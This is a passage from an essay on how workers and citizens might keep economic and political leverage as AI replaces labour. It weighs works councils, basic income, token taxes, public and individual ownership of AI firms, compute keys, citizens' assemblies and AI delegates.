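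The example leaves out several costs and savings. If running the AI during the strike cost $50,000 a day, the threshold would rise from 85% to 90%. The strike would cost the firm more if customers left for good, and less if they only delayed their purchases. The firm would also save on materials it didn't use. Other workers, such as data-centre technicians, could strike in sympathy, though American and British law prohibits most strikes of this kind.

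More importantly, a firm whose AI could cover 85% of its output would probably not keep all its staff. If it dismissed 85% of them, wages would fall to $22,500 a day. A strike by the remaining workers would then lose the firm $150,000 of income a day and save it only their wages, a net cost of $127,500. The dismissed workers would have no leverage, while each remaining worker would have as much as before, or more if nothing could leave the building without a human signature.

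### Rights that don't depend on a strike

German works councils are not allowed to call strikes. Their rights to information, to consent over monitoring and to a social plan depend on courts and arbitration boards, so they would keep these rights even if a strike cost the employer nothing. Worker directors would also keep their votes. A union contract would protect union members only until it expired, and the union would then have little leverage to negotiate a new one.

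Rights created by law could therefore outlast an employer's need for labour, but they still depend on a parliament that wants to keep them. The German reform of 1994, a last-minute political compromise, is a small warning of this dependence. Workers would need their votes to defend these rights, so how long their say at the workplace lasts would still depend partly on elections.

Most of these rights also depend on the number of employees. German workers generally elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees and a third in those with more than 500. If automation reduced a company's workforce from 2,100 to 1,900, the workers' share of seats would generally fall from half to a third, and if the workforce fell to 400, they would usually lose their seats. A workplace with fewer than five employees cannot have a works council, however much its AI produces. Legislators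 could base the thresholds on revenue instead, but then a handful of employees might hold rights meant to protect thousands.

People who have lost their jobs have no vote, because only current employees elect a works council. Council members who leave the company also lose their seats. If a workplace closes, German law lets its council stay in office until it finishes negotiating over the closure, but after that the former staff have no council.

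Representatives also have good reason to put current employees first, since current employees elect them. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer cite evidence that workplace representation led Finnish and German firms to hire less, though another German study linked it to faster job growth. An employer can shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave. A council might well accept this to avoid dismissals, but the young people who would have filled those jobs have no say.

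Unions can do somewhat more, because they can keep unemployed people as members. In Denmark and Sweden, many people stay in their union when they lose a job, partly because of its links to unemployment insurance. Those members can help choose the union's leaders and shape its demands, even though they cannot strike. An industry standards board could also reserve seats for people who had lost their jobs to AI, since its members do not all have to be current employees.

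## Adding income, ownership or computing power

Someone who has lost a job to AI has no work to withhold and, in most countries, no say in any workplace. Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed giving such people a share of the income from AI. A person can have this money without any power, but many of the plans also include votes over companies, and a few would give citizens something they could withhold.

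*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and shares that produce income. The table lists three of these proposals and adds one for computing power.

| Proposal | Money | Votes over companies | Something to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment to everyone | None | Nothing |
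| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Officials vote for the public | Nothing that individuals control |
| Individual shares | Dividends | Each holder, or a fund manager acting for them | Very little, since a company keeps running when someone sells its shares |
| Compute keys | Rent | None | Computing capacity |

### Payments that a legislature can cut

No country has adopted a permanent basic income, but trials have generally improved people's well-being without greatly reducing how much they work, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). A basic income could even give people who still have jobs more bargaining power, because they could afford to strike for longer or turn down bad work.

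Alaska has come closest, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law set the dividend formula. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete with other spending in each budget. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full dividend and make up for the cuts. The legislature did not agree, and in 2019 residents received $1,606, about half of what the formula would have given. In 2025 they received $1,000, the same as in 1982 before adjusting for inflation.

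Alaskans have kept their dividend for all that time, so such payments are not fragile. Trammell and Ho also warn against fatalism, since rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value. But Alaskans could not set the amount, even when they elected a governor who had campaigned on it. A basic income would provide security for as long as a legislature kept paying it, but little control over anything else. For example, it would give a call-centre worker no way to stop or change a voice bot.

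### Taxing the use of AI

Governments would have to fund a basic income without relying on taxes on wages. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), first circulated in March, argues for a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes. Developers often charge for tokens by the million. With a 10% tax, a developer would pay the government $0.10 for every $1 of tokens it sold.

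The cloud companies whose computers run the models would check how many tokens each developer had sold. If they couldn't verify the number from outside, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, examine how the model works. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Irwin and colleagues have not yet worked out how to tax models that people run on their own machines.

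They would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. A bank that bought AI to do its clerks' paperwork would therefore probably pay no tax on it. That fits badly with their aim of stopping the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the token tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens, and cite oil states as a warning. They exaggerate when they say that most people in countries such as Oman live in abject poverty, since Oman's rulers used oil money to greatly reduce child deaths. The tax would replace the revenue from taxing wages, but the government would still depend less on its people's work.

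### Which policies would keep working

In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues compared these taxes with other ways of sharing the gains from AI. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. As long as some essential tasks require people, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of them, companies can copy the software onto any suitable machine, so thinking becomes plentiful and machines become the scarce input. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares going to workers and AI software approach zero.

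A tax on AI software would therefore raise money at first, while a few owners receive large profits from it, but hardly any in the end. The model may underestimate the revenue from token taxes. The price of a token also has to cover the chips that produce it, so a token tax would fall partly on hardware, and its revenue might shrink more slowly.

Two policies continue to reduce inequality in the model. A government can spread the ownership of capital, or it can tax income from capital and pay out the proceeds equally as a basic income. Suppose that capital provides all income and pays $50,000 per person on average. If a government taxes this income at a rate t, someone whose capital earns k ends up with

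(1 − t)k + t × $50,000.

At a tax rate of 50%, a person with no capital receives $25,000, and a person whose capital earns $1 million is left with $525,000. This halves the gap between any two people's incomes. If the government instead took half of all capital and gave everyone an equal stake in it, each person would have the same income as under the tax.

But under the tax, a small group still owns all the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect those owners to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. Their equations include none of this, and neither elections nor lobbying can change the tax rate in them. They also assume that AI remains aligned with human interests, and they deliberately leave out the details of markets and people's preferences. Their comparison shows which policies could reduce inequality if governments maintained them, but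 not whether governments would.

### What a public fund's votes can decide

A $5 trillion public fund in the United States that paid out 4% a year would distribute $200 billion, or about $590 for each of 340 million people. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $170 trillion, more than five times the country's annual output. A fund of any plausible size would add to people's wages without replacing them, at least until AI made the economy much larger.

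Someone would also have to cast the fund's shareholder votes. Norway's fund gives citizens no dividend but helps to pay for public services. The central bank's investment managers vote its shares under rules set by the government and parliament. On average, the fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and it may hold no more than 10% of the votes in any one company. In November 2025 the managers voted against a Tesla pay plan for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion, but it passed with more than 75% of the votes cast.

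A small stake can decide a close vote, but some companies never have close votes. The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold special shares that carry most of the votes, so a public fund could buy most of the ordinary shares and still be outvoted. Even a majority shareholder votes mainly on directors, mergers and changes to the company's rules, while directors and managers decide which products to sell and to whom. A stake in an AI developer also carries no vote at the companies that deploy its systems, so to influence deployment, a fund would need large holdings in banks, insurers and retailers too.

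Owning shares may also make a government less willing to regulate. In late 2025 Norway's parliament stopped its fund from excluding more companies on ethical grounds while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that the old rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that an American government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about restricting the company's models. Kimball warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that a government owner would try to keep such companies from failing. Voters who received $590 a year from AI profits might also become less keen on rules that reduced those profits. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic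 may be looking for insurance against regulation.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions once tried to use share ownership to take control of whole companies. In 1976 the main union federation adopted a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions. If a company's yearly profit is a fraction r of the value of its shares, the funds' stake after n years is

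1 − 1/(1 + 0.2r)ⁿ.

The funds would own half of the company after 35 years if profits were 10% a year, or after 18 years if profits were 20%. Individual workers would not receive any shares, because Meidner wanted the power to be collective.

Employers fought the plan, and many voters disliked it. About 75,000 people demonstrated against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Two months later a Social Democratic government passed a much weaker version. Five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll levy. Each had to keep its stake below 8% of the votes in any listed company, and payments into the funds were to stop in 1990. After the 1991 election, a centre-right government abolished the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations.

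More than 80% of Swedish workers belonged to unions at the time, so they had about as much leverage as workers have had anywhere. They still could not get the original plan through parliament or save the weaker one. One reason may be that Swedish workers lost nothing personally when the funds closed, whereas Alaskans notice immediately when their dividend shrinks. The abolition was also democratic, coming after a party that had opposed the funds won an election, which shows that voters can undo shared ownership as well as create it.

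### The proposals of 2026

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would move much faster than Meidner's plan. Every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would hand over half of its stock as a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% dividend would give every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

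With half of the votes, the commission could block almost anything that shareholders vote on. But citizens would be several steps removed from its decisions, and a president and Senate of the same party would have a lot of control over who serves on it.

The dividend is another weakness. Munis (2026) notes in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies concerned, do not make a profit. Companies without profits can seldom pay dividends for long, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay citizens. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose the votes attached to those shares. The payments would also shrink if investors lost confidence in AI companies, as Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests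 they might.

In a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026), 69% of people supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. Yet Munis found that Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in June and was unlikely to become law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies, but that he couldn't support 50%.

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% instead and wants other AI companies to do the same. Axios described the talks in July as very preliminary, and the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Fortune (2026) reports that private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. A 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, and a 4% payout would give each American $5 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $80.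 Fortune observes that a small donation before a company goes public costs it relatively little and earns a lot of goodwill.

President Trump has also said he wants the public to have a stake in AI companies, but his advisers disagree about how to arrange it. Munis reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours a national fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. In October, the newsletter writer Cameron (2026) still described the fund as an idea under discussion in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. In Britain, the member of parliament Byrne (2026) has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*.

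### Shares in people's own names

Anthropic (2026) prefers individual accounts. Its economic policy framework would make the new children's accounts permanent and extend them in stages to all working-age adults, beginning with young people and workers whose jobs AI is most likely to affect. Shares in AI companies could partly fund the accounts, and holders could use the money to retrain or move house.

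Trammell and Ho think individual shares would give citizens more control than a public fund, because citizens can vote as shareholders without relying on the state. In practice, few would vote. Small investors in American companies vote about three in ten of their shares, and a person with one 340-millionth of the total has little reason to study a company's finances. Trump Accounts hold index funds, which own a little of many companies, and the funds' managers normally cast the votes. The accounts therefore give people money but hardly any control. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered private holdings.

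Poor holders would also be tempted to sell. Russia gave nearly all its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many soon sold theirs cheaply. Growiec and colleagues conclude that individual holdings would reduce inequality only if people could not transfer them or accumulate more. Such a rule would protect the poor from having to sell, but it would also deny them the money in an emergency, whereas Anthropic's flexible withdrawals would let them have it.

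Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. Employee share plans, the usual way for workers to become owners, would not achieve this. In most privately held American companies with such a plan, a trustee votes the employees' shares except on major matters such as a merger. Employees who leave generally have to take cash for their shares eventually. A clerk replaced by AI would therefore receive some money but lose any remaining vote. A plan for displaced workers would have to let them keep their shares.

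### A key to computing power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that a government could share out the wealth from AI and later stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mostly about national security, they suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute, the processing capacity on which AI runs. Only that citizen could switch the portion on or lease it to someone else, so citizens could withhold compute as workers now withhold labour.

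Of these proposals, this one most directly addresses whether citizens' leverage would last, because that leverage wouldn't depend on anyone needing human work. But Hendrycks and colleagues give the proposal only a few sentences and don't explain how the keys would work.

The state might cancel the keys. Manufacturers could build chips that ran only with a digital signature from the key's owner, so that a government could not use the chips merely by changing the law. But people lose keys, die and are born, so some office would have to issue new ones. An office that can replace a lost key can also give the replacement to someone else. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each replacement would make abuse harder. The manufacturer might still be able to bypass the lock, and a government that ignored the law could seize the machines and gradually install others without locks. That would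 take time, during which citizens could protest and officials could refuse to help.

Poor holders might lease all their compute to whoever paid most, just as many Russians sold their vouchers. Anyone who relied on the rent as their main income would lose it by withholding compute, as a striking worker loses wages. Holders couldn't withhold compute during a long lease, so the law would have to let them end leases at short notice, and companies would pay less for such an unreliable supply.

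One person's share of the compute would also be far too small to matter. If citizens held keys to half of a country's compute and one in ten of them withheld it, 5% of the total would be idle. Companies would give up their least valuable uses first, so they would lose less than 5% of the value their AI produced. Citizens would need something like a union to make a threat that companies noticed. A union would be easier to organise if the compute was worth more to companies than the rent citizens received for it.

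Owners could also build more capacity that has no locks. If citizens held keys to half of today's compute and the total doubled every year, their share would fall below 2% in five years. The law would have to attach keys to a fixed proportion of all new chips and prevent companies from using unlocked ones abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a related plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries cap the number of chips and robots, sell permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. A cap would keep citizens' compute scarce, but it would require countries to agree and to inspect one another's data centres.

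Even a perfect key would be as blunt a tool as blocking data centres, unless leases restricted how customers used the compute and someone could check that they complied. Criminals or a foreign government might steal many keys at once. Trammell and Ho, who discuss giving citizens "kill switches" for machines, admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous for critical infrastructure. Compute keys are a useful idea for replacing the strike, but they would need years of technical work before any government could adopt them.

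### Whether ownership has to come first

One good reason to spread ownership early is that investments need time to grow. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 5% a year after inflation holds only about $2,400 after 18 years, which is why Anthropic thinks accounts must begin before disruption is visible. Another is the commitment problem. Owners who no longer need workers could promise to share later and then break that promise. Natali adds that AI may eliminate people's roles before they see themselves as a group and organise.

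Waiting also has advantages. Nobody yet knows which companies will earn the profits from AI, and a government that took shares in today's leaders might own companies that don't earn them. Mass job losses could also create the large, angry majority that Sanders lacks in Congress. But that majority would have to act through elections alone, against owners who had become much richer.

Sweden's experience suggests that acting early is not enough, because its workers acted at the height of their power and kept nothing. Shares in citizens' own names might last longer than a yearly payment or a public fund, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. AI companies would probably use the same clause to challenge a 50% tax on their stock. A government could avoid that challenge by buying the shares, which would be much cheaper before AI companies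 had taken over most paid work.

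## Adding citizens' assemblies and AI delegates

Income and shares would not give displaced workers any part in writing the rules for AI. A citizens' assembly could, because a lottery picks its members whether or not they have jobs. The members study a question and make recommendations. A newer idea is to give each person an AI delegate, an AI system that states their preferences and bargains or votes on their behalf. Voters choose between a few parties every few years, whereas an assembly or a delegate could give an opinion on a particular use of AI.

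### How an assembly works

Sortition, or choosing people by lot for public tasks, goes back to ancient Athens. Six committees of the British House of Commons used it in 2019 to set up Climate Assembly UK, which advised on how to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 households and sent a fifth of them to poorer areas, where fewer people usually reply. A computer then picked 110 of the 1,748 people who volunteered in a stratified lottery, which chooses at random but makes the group match the population on certain characteristics. These included age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and how worried people were about climate change.

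The members met over six weekends in the first half of 2020, moving online when the pandemic began. They questioned experts and campaigners, discussed the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and voted by secret ballot. Their report came out that September.

Fewer than 6% of the invited households produced a volunteer, which is normal. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that typically only 2–5% of people accept. If they differ from the people who don't, the lottery starts from a biased pool. Suppose a share w of the population worries about AI, and that these people accept at a rate a while everyone else accepts at a rate b. The worried people's share of the volunteers is then

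wa / (wa + (1−w)b).

If half of the population worries about AI, and 6% of them accept an invitation to join a citizens' assembly compared with 3% of the others, two thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Organisers can correct this with a quota for worry about AI, but only if they know from a reliable survey what the quota should be. They can't set quotas for everything that makes people volunteer, such as free time, confidence in speaking or trust in the government.

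A small assembly can differ from the public by chance. If half of the population holds a view, a perfectly random group of 40 will usually contain between 14 and 26 people who hold it. A vote of 22 to 18 is therefore weak evidence of how the whole public would vote after studying the same material.

Organisers also influence the result by choosing the question and the experts. Members of Climate Assembly UK could say how Britain should reach its climate target, but not whether it should have one. Recruitment can also go wrong. In 2018 Ireland's assembly removed seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through acquaintances instead of at random.

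### What governments did with the recommendations

Ireland has the best-known successes. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens voted on abortion in April 2017, and 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow it for any reason. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so voters made both decisions. The assemblies mainly helped politicians face questions they had avoided for decades.

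On other matters, Irish governments followed or ignored recommendations largely as they chose. They dropped a promised referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, which the convention had also recommended. They also changed the wording of two amendments on family and care that an assembly on gender equality had proposed, and voters rejected both in March 2024.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass a climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to voters or to the officials who write regulations. The convention's 150 members met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the climate law of August 2021 weakened many others. Antoine Vergne, who advocates government by sortition, writes in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy. The environmental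 news site Reporterre found that by March 2021 the government had taken up 10% unchanged and altered another 37%. The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and partly because a weakened proposal can count as a success or a failure. The members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, made its citizens' assemblies permanent in 2019. A council of 24 former assembly members, rather than politicians, chooses the topics, and a lottery picks 25 to 50 people for each assembly. The regional parliament can reject an assembly's recommendations, but it must discuss them with the members and give reasons. The council later follows up on the accepted ones. Belgium's federal parliament makes labour law, so East Belgium's assemblies could not stop a bank from replacing its clerks with AI even if the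 regional parliament accepted everything they recommended.

Citizens' assemblies can discuss an issue quickly, but acting on their recommendations takes time. Irish voters decided on abortion 13 months after the assembly had voted, and France passed its climate law 22 months after the convention first met. Vergne argues that assemblies can keep pace with AI because they can reconvene quickly, but an assembly without powers of its own can change policy only as fast as the government it advises, so it does little to improve reach.

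The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving assemblies binding powers would require everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. After weeks of study, members may also think differently from the public they resemble. A power to delay would be easier to defend. For example, a law could let an assembly suspend a new use of AI for six months, after which the legislature would have to vote on it. This would come close to passing the refusal test without giving a few dozen people a permanent veto.

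### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have organised some of the best-known public consultations on AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One winner produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccine information, with more than 72% support across Democrats, Republicans and independents. Several teams found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which is a form of the self-selection problem that assemblies also face. OpenAI did not commit to following any of the results, but it created a team to build public input into its models.

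OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how that team later asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. An AI system ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the AI system's about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

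Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on rules from the public. It already trained its AI systems using a "constitution", a written list of principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it invited Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The participants did not discuss the statements with one another. They matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because others had been confused in trials.

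After moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

score = P(A agrees) × P(B agrees).

They accepted statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and just miss the cutoff. This scoring protects the smaller group. A statement supported by 99% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would score only 0.40, even though more than three quarters of all participants agreed with it.

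Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* found that the public's constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one written by Anthropic's staff. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A small test model trained on it was as capable as one trained on the staff's version and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. But Anthropic kept the staff's version for its product, Claude. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports one change from the exercise, a new principle about understanding and being accessible to people with disabilities.

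In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the new constitution does not mention the public experiment. Abiri also describes the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which makes the disagreement sound larger than it was, because a principle that appears on only one list does not necessarily contradict the other list.

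AI can also help people deliberate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. An AI system read each group's opinions, drafted a statement all its members might accept, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that such tools could let far more people take part than the tens or hundreds in a traditional assembly. But whoever controls the software that summarises the opinions gains some influence over what the group appears to think.

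Universities and governments have also started to use assemblies for AI. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, gathered 40 randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland. Its *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they made 20 non-binding proposals on privacy, transparency and human control. Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026) reports that about 65 Brussels residents began advising their regional government on responsible digital technology in autumn 2026.

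| Exercise | Who set the question | What changed in a product | Whom the result bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI, then the ten teams | Nothing directly | Nobody |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | One added principle in Claude 3 | Nobody |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec | Nobody |
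| Swiss assembly, 2025 | A university | Nothing directly | Nobody |
| Brussels assembly, 2026 | The regional government | Nothing directly | Nobody, since the members only advise |

Ireland has a lot of experience with citizens' assemblies but has been slow to use one for AI. A parliamentary committee included an assembly among the 85 recommendations in its first report on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee recommended one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is also little sign of popular demand in Britain, where a petition for an assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

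### Democratic inputs and democratic control

None of these exercises covered whether employers should be allowed to replace staff with AI. Yet in Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, and 64% of people shared it. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI could say how a chatbot should answer, but a bank could still replace its clerks with a chatbot that answered politely and without bias.

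Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, explain this as the difference between democratic inputs and democratic control. A company that accepts inputs decides which questions are open, and it is likely to exclude those where the public interest conflicts with its investors' returns. In the company exercises, the company had the final say when it disagreed with the public, whereas under democratic control it would have to comply or persuade a public body to change the rule.

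A company can fairly reply that about 1,000 people, whom it recruited and screened itself, have no mandate to make rules for all its users. Abiri responds that public institutions should organise the process and make developers follow the result. This would give participants control over developers instead of only input, but a legislature would need separate rules for the banks and other companies that deploy the developers' systems.

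The political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests in the Noema essay *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise a global deliberation, since their chatbots could question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. These executives would also control the agenda. In a later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose an assembly independent of companies and governments. They argue that rival developers might all slow down if each could trust the others to do so, and that an assembly could be a witness they all believed. That might help, but the assembly's members would depend on inspectors to find out what the developers were doing.

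Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to technical investigations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that members can set norms about safety and responsibility but usually lack the specialist knowledge to work out why an AI system failed. Sharing the details with them could also reveal dangerous information. An assembly is much better suited to deciding whether a call centre should have to keep human staff, because that question is mostly about what people value.

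### Bots that vote and bargain

An assembly hears from a few dozen people, while AI delegates could in principle represent everyone. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a personal bot. People would teach it their preferences by answering questions and sharing data. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes how the bots would then negotiate with one another to write and approve laws, doing some or all of the work of elected politicians. A citizen could support one party's health policy and another's tax policy, which a vote for a single candidate doesn't allow.

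Hidalgo and two colleagues tested part of this in 2024 using proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on people's choices between some of the proposals and had the models predict their other choices. This was more accurate than assuming that people always agree with the candidate closest to their own politics.

Other schemes use delegates to bargain or discuss. In 2023, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained models to stand in for individual members of a group trying to agree on a statement. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that AI agents could negotiate private settlements that are now too much trouble to arrange, such as compensation for a neighbour's noise. In a call centre, each worker's delegate could state how much the worker would want to be paid to accept a voice bot. But the bank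 would have to pay that amount only if the workers had a right to refuse the bot, and a delegate can't create that right. Poorer people would also settle for less than richer people.

Shareholder votes may be an easier place to start, since fund managers already cast many small investors' votes. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. They propose that an AI system should learn each investor's views and estimate the probability πᵢ that investor i would support a proposal. If the investor holds a share vᵢ of the fund, total support is

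Σ vᵢπᵢ.

The fund could divide its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct their representative. The system could eventually predict how people would vote if they had time to study the issue, but people would find it harder to show that such a prediction was wrong. Someone with $1 million in the fund would still have a thousand times as much voting power as someone with $1,000. The 98% who ignored Vanguard's offer might also not spend time teaching an AI system.

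### How accurately AI predicts people's views

The most encouraging results come from long interviews. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a standard social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. Its accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than when it was given only demographic information.

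A later, broader test was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared Americans with their "digital twins", models given detailed information about each person, in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Many of these outcomes had nothing to do with politics, and newer models may do better. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

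Errors like these would matter even if they were random. Suppose that a group supports a proposal by a margin M, and that its members' delegates vote correctly with probability a, whichever side a member is on. The expected margin among the delegates is then

M(2a − 1).

Delegates that were right 70% of the time would pass on 40% of the group's margin, compared with only 20% for delegates that were right 60% of the time. Poorer people with slightly less accurate delegates could therefore have half as much effect on the result as richer people, even though everyone had one vote. Errors that favoured one side could do more damage, because they could turn a majority into a minority.

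### Who would control the delegates

AI representatives may be hard to bribe, and Fulay and colleagues call them "incorruptible", but the company that trains them could change how millions of them vote at once. It could even do so by accident, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A law could require companies to let people move their delegate to a competitor, and inspectors could regularly compare delegates' votes with their owners' opinions. People could also check the votes themselves, but studying every vote would take much of the effort that a delegate is meant to save.

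A delegate would also endanger the secret ballot. To represent someone well, it would have to keep a detailed record of that person's political views. An employer or government that obtained the record could predict how the person would vote, even on questions nobody had asked yet.

People might also stop forming their own opinions. Lechterman points out that Hidalgo's plan leaves out public debate, in which people test their preferences and sometimes drop them. A delegate trained on its owner's past opinions might repeat a view that the owner would give up after hearing a good argument. Fulay and colleagues worry that people who hand over their decisions will lose interest in them, but also suggest that a delegate could alert its owner to important votes and explain them. The best use of the technology may be to help people prepare for decisions they then make themselves.

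AI delegates would have only as much authority as the law gave them. If a million of them voted against a bank's voice bot, the bank could treat the result as a detailed opinion poll unless a law required it to stop using the bot. A parliament that made delegates' votes binding could also reverse that decision. Delegates could make protest easier by helping their owners agree on a boycott or move their accounts to another bank on the same day, but this would hurt the bank only if it still needed those customers.

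## Judging proposals to let experts, markets or AI decide

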